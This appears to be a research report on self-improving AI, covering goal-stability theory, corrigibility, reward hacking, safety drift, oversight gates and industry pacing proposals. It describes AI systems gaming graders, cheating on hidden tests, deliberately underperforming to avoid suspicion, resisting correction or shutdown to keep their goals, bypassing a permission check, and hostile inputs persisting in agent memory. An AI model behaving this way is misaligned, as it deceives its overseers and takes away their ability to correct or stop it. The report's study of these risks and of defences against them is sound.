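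The argument uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point for any continuous rule that maps a compact, convex set into itself. Goertzel interprets these three conditions for an AI system. Continuity means that a small change in goals only slightly changes the probabilities of different behaviours. Convexity means that a blend of two workable patterns of behaviour is also workable. Compactness means that the states the system might reach lie within a limited range, perhaps because its hardware is limited.

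Schauder's theorem shows that a fixed point exists but not how to find it. On the numbers from 0 to 1, the rule "subtract the number from 1" has a fixed point at 0.5, but applying the rule repeatedly from 0.2 only alternates between 0.8 and 0.2. The system therefore has to search for a fixed point. Goertzel suggests dividing the possibilities into regions, training a model to predict which regions are likely to contain one, and examining those more closely. In practice, the system might simulate many modified versions of itself and reject those that change too much. He expects this method to suit systems with far more computing power than people or early general AI would have.

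Goertzel concludes from this search that the second approach promotes self-understanding. A system can only search its possible modifications if it can predict what they would do, so it should prefer changes that leave it able to understand itself, and simplify any part that becomes too complicated. The contraction approach gives the system less reason to do this, because it only has to find the next, smaller step. The argument explains why self-understanding would be useful to such a system, but provides no evidence that the system could achieve it. The editor in Agentic Harness Engineering, for instance, predicted few of the tasks that its edits broke.

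Goertzel expects real systems to combine the two kinds of metagoal. A system might let its goals evolve when it could do so safely and return to goal stability when it was uncertain. If its goals remained badly unsatisfied, it would accept more change, and if neither metagoal seemed compatible with its survival or growth, it could set both aside. This last provision is worrying because people who planned to shut the system down would make its survival infeasible, which would release it from its limits when people most needed those limits to hold.

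### Should some parts be unchangeable?

A more direct way to preserve goals is to put them, or the mechanisms that enforce them, where the system cannot edit them. Goertzel does not think this will work for systems at or above the human level, because their adaptive parts will bypass the fixed ones. A system that deals with people could also persuade or bribe someone to change a supposedly fixed component. Human values are ambiguous and keep developing, so a fixed version may not be coherent. Adding other AI systems as guardians helps only if the guardians have suitable motives.

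Omohundro makes a similar case against trying to block self-improvement. If a modification would serve a system's goals, the system will try to get around any barrier to it. A system that could not edit its own code might build another agent to run the improved version, or add a layer of software on top of the fixed code and edit that instead.

But a system that can change everything about itself can also change whatever would have corrected it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that an agent might keep performing well in the short term while it alters how it learns or which edits it accepts, so that later feedback has less effect. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove a related result about capacity, roughly the variety of patterns a system's possible models can fit. If self-modification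 can increase capacity without limit, a task that the system could once learn from a finite number of examples may become unlearnable. They propose accepting a change only if it improves performance on validation data and keeps capacity below a cap. The proof assumes that examples come independently from an unchanging source, which would rarely be true of an agent in the world. The cap also protects learning only if the system cannot remove it.

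Yang's proposal puts the parts that the agent cannot alter, such as its evaluator and shutdown mechanism, under a different administrator and, for high-risk systems, on a separate machine. The agent receives only short-lived credentials for particular purposes, and the system refuses an action if a credential has expired or an audit record is incomplete. This protects against workarounds better than a locked file inside the agent would, but the agent could still try to persuade the people who administer the protected parts.

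Goertzel's objections also apply more strongly to some components than to others. Human values develop, which is a good reason not to freeze a list of values, but no reason to let a system edit its audit log or its off switch. And if adaptable parts can work around a fixed component, they can also work around a metagoal, as he concedes in his own list of failures. The advantage of a metagoal is that a system that really pursues it has no motive to evade it. External controls are useful if the system's motivation turns out to be faulty, so there is a good case for using both.

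### When the first goals are wrong

Goal stability is desirable only if the goals are worth keeping. When Everitt and colleagues call self-modification harmless for a realistic agent, they measure harm by the agent's first utility function and assume that this function captures what people want. If it does not, the same stability will keep the agent pursuing the wrong goals.

Suppose people want a coding agent to write working software, but its utility function counts only the percentage of tests that pass. The agent gets 100% by weakening the tests. Its developers notice and prepare a corrected utility function, under which it would leave the tests alone and pass 80%. The correction would therefore lower the agent's score on its present function from 100% to 80%. A realistic agent that foresaw this would reject the correction and would have a reason to stop the developers from making it.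 By the same reasoning, Omohundro expects a chess robot to resist being switched off, because it cannot play chess while off.

Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts this kind of correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which an agent treats the people who set and enforce its goals as another part of the environment to influence. A realistic agent that is supposed to revise its utility function as it learns more about human values may modify itself to stop learning, because future revisions would work against its current function. It may also give up exploration that lowers its expected score, even though exploring could reveal that its picture of the world is wrong.

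One possible remedy is to keep the goal fixed as "do what these people want" and let the system learn what that is. Accepting a correction then serves the goal, because the correction tells the system more about what they want. This removes the conflict as long as the system treats people's instructions as good evidence of what they want. But if its method of interpreting them is wrong, it could become confident in a mistaken view of what they want and resist attempts to correct it.

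Metagoals can obstruct correction in the same way. In the example with *c* = 0.8, the eleventh change could move the goals by at most about 0.011, and that change and all later ones could add up to only about 0.05. If people discovered at that point that the goals were wrong by 0.3, correcting them would violate the metagoal. Under a fixed limit of 0.01 per change, the same correction would take 30 steps, and the system would act on partly wrong goals until the last step was complete.

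Designers could exempt human corrections from the limit, but the system would then have to keep that exemption as it rewrote itself. If its current goals did not include being correctable, it would have the same reason to remove the exemption as to reject the correction. Less rational systems also have this problem. Tětek and colleagues see their result as another reason to study corrigibility, because an agent that can drift away from good goals needs people who can bring it back.

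## What has gone wrong in self-improvement loops that were run?

The theorems on goal stability describe idealised agents, but researchers have also observed failures in real self-improvement loops. Some systems learned to satisfy the evaluator without doing the task, and some relied on an evaluator that shared their mistakes. Others became less safe without being attacked, or stored an error that affected later versions. Nearly all the evidence comes from controlled experiments, many of them small, so it shows what can happen more reliably than how often it happens.

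### Taking credit for discoveries

The oldest well-documented case is Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that tried to discover new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb for making discoveries). Its heuristics could examine and change other heuristics. Each had a "worth" of up to 1,000, which reflected how useful it had been. Eurisko also kept a creator field for its concepts. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, this field always named Lenat at first, but increasingly named a heuristic.

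*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes an early machine-made heuristic, H59, that quickly reached a worth of 999. At first, nobody could see why. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This could happen without any intention to cheat, because Eurisko favoured whatever had a high worth and adding a name to the list was an easy way to get one.

The fault was hard to fix because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not modify it, much as Yang proposed for evaluators more than forty years later. Another problem was a heuristic that directed Eurisko to eliminate all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. By chance, that heuristic was among the first Eurisko eliminated, which solved the problem.

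Lenat sometimes wanted Eurisko to exploit the rules. It designed the fleets that won a national tournament of a space-combat game in 1981 and 1982, largely by finding loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. This counted as a success because Lenat's aim was to win the tournament, but the same search would have failed if he had wanted to learn about real naval design.

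Modern systems exploit their scores too. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that one variant of the system raised its score without fixing the fault the score was supposed to track. A score can also become misleading without any exploit, as A-Evolve-Training's internal score did.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model that does what its developers intend is hard to tell apart from one that does whatever its grader rewards, because the two behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader:

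1. The researchers generated thousands of false documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. They generated a matching set with the two preferences reversed.
3. They trained one copy of a model on each set.
4. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

The two preferences need to conflict because a model might otherwise assume that people want whatever the grader rewards. The researchers checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of these each model was trained to please.

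They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The run included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

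| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was therefore much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations where the options differed only in style, such as single or double quotation marks. The model's choices between users' and leadership's preferences changed comparatively little, so training had not simply made it more responsive to everyone's preferences.

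This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, though the honesty result compares only two stages of one run and the beliefs were artificial. People designed o3's training, so o3 was not improving itself. The result still matters here because a system that retrained itself on rewards would put its successors through the same kind of training, perhaps many times.

Reward-seeking is also hard to train away. A model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks, so there is nothing to penalise. Højmark and colleagues cite inoculation prompting as a partial remedy. It narrows the gap between the instructions and what training rewards, but it can still leave unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

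Released models have also shown signs of cheating, mostly in tests and training rather than ordinary use. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model put code into its submissions that revealed information about hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A self-improvement loop that relied on such a model's test scores could keep a change that only made the model better at cheating.

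### When the evaluator shares the mistake

An evaluator can also fail without being exploited. Correct answers are expensive to collect, so some methods let a model reward itself, often by answering a question several times and treating its most frequent answer as correct. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is unstable.

Suppose a model answers a question 16 times, giving answer A 12 times, B three times and C once. It rewards every A and nothing else. If A is right, all 16 rewards are correct. If B is right, 15 of them are wrong, because the model rewards 12 wrong answers and gives nothing for three right ones. Training then makes A more common, so the model becomes more confident in its mistake and less likely to answer B.

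A softer rule rewards each answer according to how often it appears, so A earns 0.75 and B about 0.19. If B is right, this rule reduces the average error in the rewards from 0.94 to 0.72, but A still earns four times as much as B.

Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic with correct rewards, then added different kinds of errors to the rewards to see which did the most damage. With more errors, performance levelled off at a lower point, and with enough of them, training collapsed. For the same amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Tying the rewards to the model's own confidence strengthened learning when the model's most common answer was right, but reinforced its mistakes when that answer was wrong.

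They also compared sources of reward on harder mathematics, using a model with 7 billion weights. The table shows averages over six benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Attempts that were correct | Problems solved in at least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's judgement of its work | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Its most frequent answer | 33.0% | 47.1% |
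| Two models' pooled answers | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Known correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Self-judgement cut the model's accuracy by about half. Rewarding the most frequent answer improved average accuracy (first column) and made the model more consistent, but it also increased the number of problems the model failed on all eight attempts (second column). Tracking only average accuracy would have missed this increase.

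The pooled method is a tested fix in which two models each supply half of the attempts and learn from different questions, so one can disagree with the other's confident mistakes. On average, it did almost as well as training with known answers. But it only works where the models disagree. When the pooled majority was wrong, its rewards were still off by about 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues trace both self-confirming loops and model collapse to weak evaluators, and a second model strengthens the evaluator only to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's.

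### Becoming less safe without an attacker

A loop can also improve performance as intended while damaging something that nobody is measuring. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such safety drift in systems that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow. The rows below come from different agents and tests, so they show changes within each system but can't show which kind of change is most dangerous. The figures for weights are for SEAgent, a computer-operating agent, and come from *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026).

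| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unsafe completion rate | 39.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Unsafe results when reusing a tool | – | 65.5% | – |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Every model that updated its weights by training on data it had generated became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In longer runs of 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. After training on practice tasks it had chosen itself, SEAgent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites. A round of safety training raised another model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

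A coding agent spent three rounds distilling strategies from ordinary software problems into a memory. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code. The share of harmful requests it completed successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Refusals fell by more than that, so many of its attempts to comply failed. The fix was to tell the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules.

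An agent can also learn a bad shortcut from its memories. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent had records linking an action to good ratings, then received a new request for which that action would be wrong. In one, a medical agent that had earned good ratings for reassurance told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Seven leading models made unsafe choices in an average of 71.8% of cases with the memories and in none without them. The instruction about references reduced the average to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the records, these figures measure how models respond to misleading experience, not how often they would acquire it.

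In a separate simulation, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then gave an unjustified refund and received a high rating. By round 60, its safety had collapsed because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. The simulation covered only one scenario, with ten test questions at each check, but it suggests that occasional audits could miss a sudden change.

**Tools.** Eight models each wrote a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task that called for more care. Some of the tools were insecure. In other cases the tool was sound, but the agent skipped a check that the new task required. One agent built a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The 65.5% figure has no earlier value to compare with, so it doesn't show how much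 reuse added to the risk.

An optimiser spent 20 rounds improving a system's workflow for solving programming problems. It replaced a single attempt with three attempts and a step that selected the best one. The selection step tended to choose detailed answers, and a working harmful program is more detailed than a refusal. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of requests and the system refused only when all three did, it would refuse 0.363³, or about 4.8%. The observed rate was 5.6%. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, but this mechanism could explain most of the drop in refusals. Telling the selection step to consider safety helped only a little.

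### Adding an outside supervisor

In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate fix on two self-training frameworks. In both, one part of the system sets tasks, another attempts them, and both learn from the results. A separate language model supervises the system by reviewing the tasks, reasoning, answers and test results. Its comments describe faults without supplying solutions, and the system adds a summary of them to the prompt for later steps.

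The table gives each result before self-training, after it, and after self-training with the supervisor.

| Starting model | Success rate of harmful requests | Resistance to misleading memories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 15.6 → 24.1 → 22.5 | 53.7 → 58.5 → 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.9 → 19.7 → 19.1 | 56.1 → 36.6 → 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 18.2 → 21.1 → 16.2 | 58.5 → 53.7 → 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 13.7 → 15.6 → 13.9 | 73.2 → 65.9 → 70.7 |
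| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 → 16.0 → 10.0 | 56.1 → 29.3 → 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2 → 12.8 → 7.9 | 61.0 → 34.1 → 73.2 |

Drift was common but not universal. Without the supervisor, harmful requests succeeded more often in three of the six models and less often in the other three, while resistance to misleading memories fell in five. The supervisor made harmful requests succeed less often in every model, with small and mixed effects on coding and mathematics. It also did better than a fixed safety prompt in 25 of 30 comparisons across all the measures. It did not always restore the starting level, and the smallest model remained much easier to misuse than it was at the start. The resistance scores are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests the test had 41 cases, so a difference of 5 points is probably only two cases.

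Reviewing 30% to 40% of the material achieved nearly the full benefit of supervision. Comments on the test results mattered most. Removing them lowered performance by an average of 14.3% across five measures, while removing other kinds of comment lowered it by 1.7% to 6.2%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from evidence produced by running code rather than from the supervisor's opinions. The supervisor belongs to the same Qwen family as the models it reviews, so it may miss some of the same errors they miss.

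Correcting drift can cause new problems. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding examples of refusals to an agent's experience made it safer but also led it to refuse harmless requests.

### Errors that reach later versions

If an agent keeps nothing between sessions, restarting it ends the effect of a bad input. But a self-improving agent may store the input's influence in its memory, a skill or its weights. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that the influence can persist after whoever supplied the input has lost access. It can also reach other agents that share the same memories or skills.

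Researchers tested hostile inputs on Hermes, an open-source framework whose agents update themselves. All 40 inputs persisted, and the framework's own security scanner blocked only one of them. Hermes is real software, but these were deliberate tests, not incidents among users. They show that a scanner is not enough if it doesn't cover the route by which the agent changes itself.

Simple warnings help with some hostile inputs. When Shao and colleagues offered agents outside code with harmful parts hidden in it, the most cautious of six models refused to turn it into a tool only 7.3% of the time. An instruction to assess the code's safety before using it raised the model's refusal rate to 69.0%, so it still accepted the code almost a third of the time.

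Persistent errors can arise without an attacker. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that gets around a permission check to complete one repair, then stores the workaround as a general repair skill. The agent uses the skill in later tasks without a record of why the workaround once seemed acceptable.

An agent can also write such an error into memory again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from an error that only affects later behaviour. If a faulty rule shapes the agent's next attempts, and the agent then draws a new rule from those attempts, the new rule may contain the same fault, in which case deleting the first rule would not remove the fault.

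The paper proposes keeping the records of what happened, but deriving new rules for each task and discarding them afterwards. This prevents a faulty rule from persisting directly, although the attempts it influenced stay in the records. Another proposal, MemTX, records where each memory came from and what depends on it, so that a correction to a bad memory can also be applied to the memories derived from it.

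There is still little evidence from systems in live use. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists one study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which unsafe practices spread between agents in a live setting.

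## How can people oversee a system that changes itself?

An error stored in a system's memory or weights can affect every later version, so people overseeing a self-improving system have to check its changes as well as its behaviour. They can choose what the system may change, review proposed changes, test the successor, approve it for use, or restore an earlier version. The evidence they get depends on what is changing.

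| Point of control | Code | Memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what may change | Which files the system can write to | Which kinds of entry it can add or edit | Which data and training methods it can use, but not which abilities will change |
| Reviewing a proposal | The exact lines that will change | The exact text, but not when the system will use it | The training data and settings, before training |
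| Testing the successor | Its behaviour on the test tasks | Its behaviour, and a log of the entries it used | Its behaviour on the test tasks, though any other ability may also have changed |
| Approving its use | A check that the installed code is the code people tested | The same check, valid until the system adds an entry | A check that the model in use is the copy people tested |
| Restoring an old version | An exact copy | An exact copy, if the system kept old versions of its entries | An exact copy, without anything learned since |

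Changes to weights are the hardest to review. As Shao and colleagues' self-trained models showed, a reviewer could read every training example, find nothing harmful, and still approve a less safe model. The problem would be found only if somebody tested the trained model for it. Restoring the old model would then stop further harm, but it would not undo what the new one had already done, such as sending an email.

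### Changes that people can read

Designers can make review easier by letting the system change only a short, readable text that guides its decisions. *SHARP* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated stock-trading agent. A language model reads the news about each stock and predicts its return by following a list of rules, and only the rules can change. Each rule has a condition and an action. For example, if the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, is above 25, the model lowers its predictions of rising prices by 30%.

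The system revises the rules in five rounds:

1. It applies the current rules to four months of market data. One agent then examines the 20 worst days for recurring mistakes and identifies the rules responsible.
2. Another agent proposes a limited number of edits, each of which adds, removes or adjusts a single rule.
3. The system tries the edited rules on a further month of data. It accepts them unless their return falls more than a set amount below the best so far.

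The system then freezes the best set of rules and applies it to the next two months of data. A person can read the frozen rules and override any of them.

One initial rule guarded against acting on old news. If a stock had already moved more than 3% in the direction the news suggested, the model cut the strength of its prediction by 70%. For AI and technology stocks, the system reversed this rule and followed the trend, which suited the 2025 rally in AI stocks. A person reading that edit can ask what will happen when the rally ends, and one month of test data is not enough to tell.

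Restricting the edits also improved performance. With GPT-4o-mini trading technology stocks, the initial rules returned 7.3% over the test months and the edited rules returned 33.2%. A version that could rewrite its instructions freely lost 12.1%, although it started from the same rules and had to pass the same test. There were only three test periods, so Chen, Zhu and colleagues treat the results as an indication rather than proof of a lasting advantage. The experiments didn't test whether people who read the rules would catch a bad one. The record of which rules led to which trades may also be wrong, because the model itself generates it.

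### A review gate for an agent's own code

Most self-improving agents can change much more than a list of rules. Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, describe a coding agent that rewrites its own tools, prompts and core program. Each change has to pass through a gate:

1. A fixed program runs basic checks, such as whether the change makes the code too large.
2. It computes a "fingerprint" of the proposed change, a short code that would be different if anyone altered the text.
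3. A panel of language models reviews the change against a written constitution that the agent cannot delete. The change cannot pass if too few of them respond.
4. In the most thorough setting, another model reviews how the change affects the whole program. A cheaper setting skips this step.
5. The program computes the fingerprint again and stops if it has changed, so the agent cannot install anything the panel did not see.

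AI models review the changes, and the design does not require a person to approve each one, so the process is nearly a closed loop. The owner decides whether the agent may edit its own code and, if so, whether that includes the files that govern it. The owner can also restore an earlier version, and controls a spending cap and an emergency stop that the agent cannot override.

A short edit can have a large effect. Ouroboros can change which language models it uses, so editing one setting could give it a more capable model or one that refuses fewer harmful requests. Razzhigaev and colleagues therefore treat a change of model as something to audit, like a change to the code.

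One Ouroboros agent, called Hope, has been talking to the public and modifying itself since February 2026. When people noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and installed a fix. By 6 August, after 161 days, it had made 1,085 changes to itself. Its reviewers had recently blocked 63.5% of its attempted changes, but that rate doesn't show how many faults they missed. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers can share the agent's blind spots. A better test would be to plant known faults in proposed changes and count how many the reviewers approve.

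Ouroboros also has excellent benchmark results, including 86.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 after an audit removed one success that had used a shortcut. The tests used frozen copies that could not modify themselves. Freezing a copy is the right way to test it, but the result applies only to that copy, and Hope has kept changing separately.

Restoring an old version depends on controls outside the agent. In one incident, a deletion removed nearly all of Hope's unsaved work, and a rescue mechanism started before the operator had reset the system. The mechanism was useful here, but one that preserves the agent's present state could also interfere with a person trying to replace it. Razzhigaev and colleagues therefore keep the power to halt or restore the agent in a separate supervising program. They recorded no case of the agent resisting a shutdown.

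### How small risks add up

Even a careful gate will let some faults through. Suppose each accepted change has an independent 1% chance of containing a serious fault that every check missed. The chance of at least one such fault after *n* changes is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each change had an independent 1% chance of introducing a fault, the chance of at least one fault would be about 10% after 10 changes and 63% after 100. After 1,085 changes, the number Hope made, at least one fault would be almost certain, and the expected number would be about 11. The 1% is illustrative, since nobody has measured Hope's rate. To keep the total risk over 100 changes below 5%, the risk per change would have to be about 1 in 2,000 or lower.

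A second reviewer helps only if it catches faults the first one misses. Suppose the 1% risk per change arises because a tenth of changes contain a fault and the first reviewer misses a tenth of those. A second reviewer that independently misses a tenth of faults would reduce the risk per change to 0.1%, and the risk over 100 changes to just under 10%. If it missed the same faults as the first, the risk over 100 changes would still be 63%.

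The risk per change may also rise over time, because a fault in the tests or the review code, unlike one in a report's layout, makes later faults easier to miss. If people can examine only some changes, they should start with those that affect the improvement procedure.

### When people can't read every change

Hope made nearly seven changes a day. If one person could carefully review five a day, about 280 changes would have been left unreviewed after 161 days. The owner could slow the agent to the reviewer's pace, have the reviewer read only a sample, or have other AI models review the changes instead. Without one of these, the reviewer would probably start approving changes without reading them.

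Sampling works better for repeated faults than for isolated ones. A person who reads a random fifth of the changes has a 20% chance of reading the one that contains an isolated fault. If the same fault occurs in ten changes, the chance of reading at least one of them is 89%.

A backlog also makes mistakes harder to undo. If people found a fault in Hope's code 30 days late, about 200 later changes could depend on it. Restoring the version from before the fault would discard all of those changes, and removing only the faulty change might break some of them.

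The same problem is larger at AI companies. An engineer at Anthropic who once read everything a colleague wrote would now have 45 times as much to read, based on the company's reported rise in daily code per engineer. Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude accelerates its work. It plans to record all critical development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. AI could check far more than people could read, but the AI reviewers may share the faults they are looking for.

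### Thresholds for faster progress

Some AI companies have set thresholds at which self-improvement calls for stronger safeguards. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic would meet its threshold if it had a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also meet the threshold if it observed or expected a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

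On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, it said in a securities filing that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The statements are compatible because the filing was about the direction of the company's research, not that one model.

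Including expectations allows an earlier warning, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic has admitted that it once recognized a significant acceleration only in hindsight.

Meeting the threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic plans more security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports with outside review, and says it is still evaluating the implications. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports one reason the company moved away from stricter consequences. Under the old policy, reaching a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. The new policy makes it easier to declare this honestly, but doing so now commits the company to less.

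Other companies have defined their thresholds differently. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the highest self-improvement threshold was either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates progress beyond historical rates and another for AI that can fully automate, at a similar cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI. Two companies could therefore be progressing equally fast when only one has crossed its threshold.

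### Waiting before the next round

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large amount of data. According to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident prompted the delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January.

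As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This delays the recursive step, in which one model helps build the next. Amodei suggests that the law should at first require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new model every 60 days, a 60-day wait would keep its research one model behind.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). It estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. A wait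 of 60 to 90 days would postpone them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

The longer delay has the smaller effect because it happens only once and research continues in the meantime, so the postponed model can be trained with better methods. A waiting period applies to every new model, so each one starts helping with research later, and the lost time adds up.

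### Proposed limits and government positions

A company that slows down alone can lose its lead, so some proposals would cover the whole industry. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*) reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in AI ability.

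*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for such limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A lower score means better prediction, so a limit would prohibit models that score below an agreed figure.

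Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity would also miss gains like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, which come from improving the harness around an unchanged model.

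On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposed compact is an aim for negotiations and does not yet specify what a company would have to measure or stop doing.

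*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wider controls on the pace of AI. By "full", Amodei means that models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it. He also wants the government to be able to block a model's training and internal use, as well as its release.

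### Should development continue?

Amodei argues for continuing to develop AI because he thinks the risk depends on how developers build it, and that the right choices can make the risk very small. He expects great benefits from AI, especially in medicine, and thinks that if democracies stopped, authoritarian states would build it first. He favours slowing down enough for safety work to keep up, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He also argues that a leading company can raise standards at other companies, because competitors copy practices that attract staff and customers.

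The AI Futures Project thinks AI research and development should pause as soon as possible. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China, so doing so would probably require an international agreement. A pause would provide more time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating one. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

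The two positions differ most on how long it will take to learn to make very capable AI safe. Lifland does not think people will know how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence within a year or two, even with AI's help. Nobody has good data on this. An unnecessary pause would delay medical advances and might let a less careful developer take the lead. Continuing for too long could produce systems that people can no longer check or correct.

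Whether to rely on companies' own safeguards also depends on their incentives. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate and argues that by racing to stay ahead, the company encourages others to race too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concludes from the company's prospectus that its core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement and that it expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't. Such a company can still choose to wait, but it has a strong reason not to wait long.

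The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. According to a summary from Fudan University, the proposal depends on verification because a company that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so well-resourced companies in several countries would have to pause under the same conditions.

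### Why outsiders cannot yet check a limit

If companies agreed not to let AI more than double their pace of progress, an inspector would have to know how fast each company was improving and how fast it would have improved without AI. METR tried to assess this for Anthropic with access to an unredacted risk report. It calculated that the report's figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just below Anthropic's threshold of 2. METR thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. An outsider with less data would have little chance of settling the question.

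A limit on computing power would be easier to define. But the same chips can serve customers or run research, and an outside observer of a data centre cannot easily tell which. Counting chips would also miss improvements that come from better software alone.

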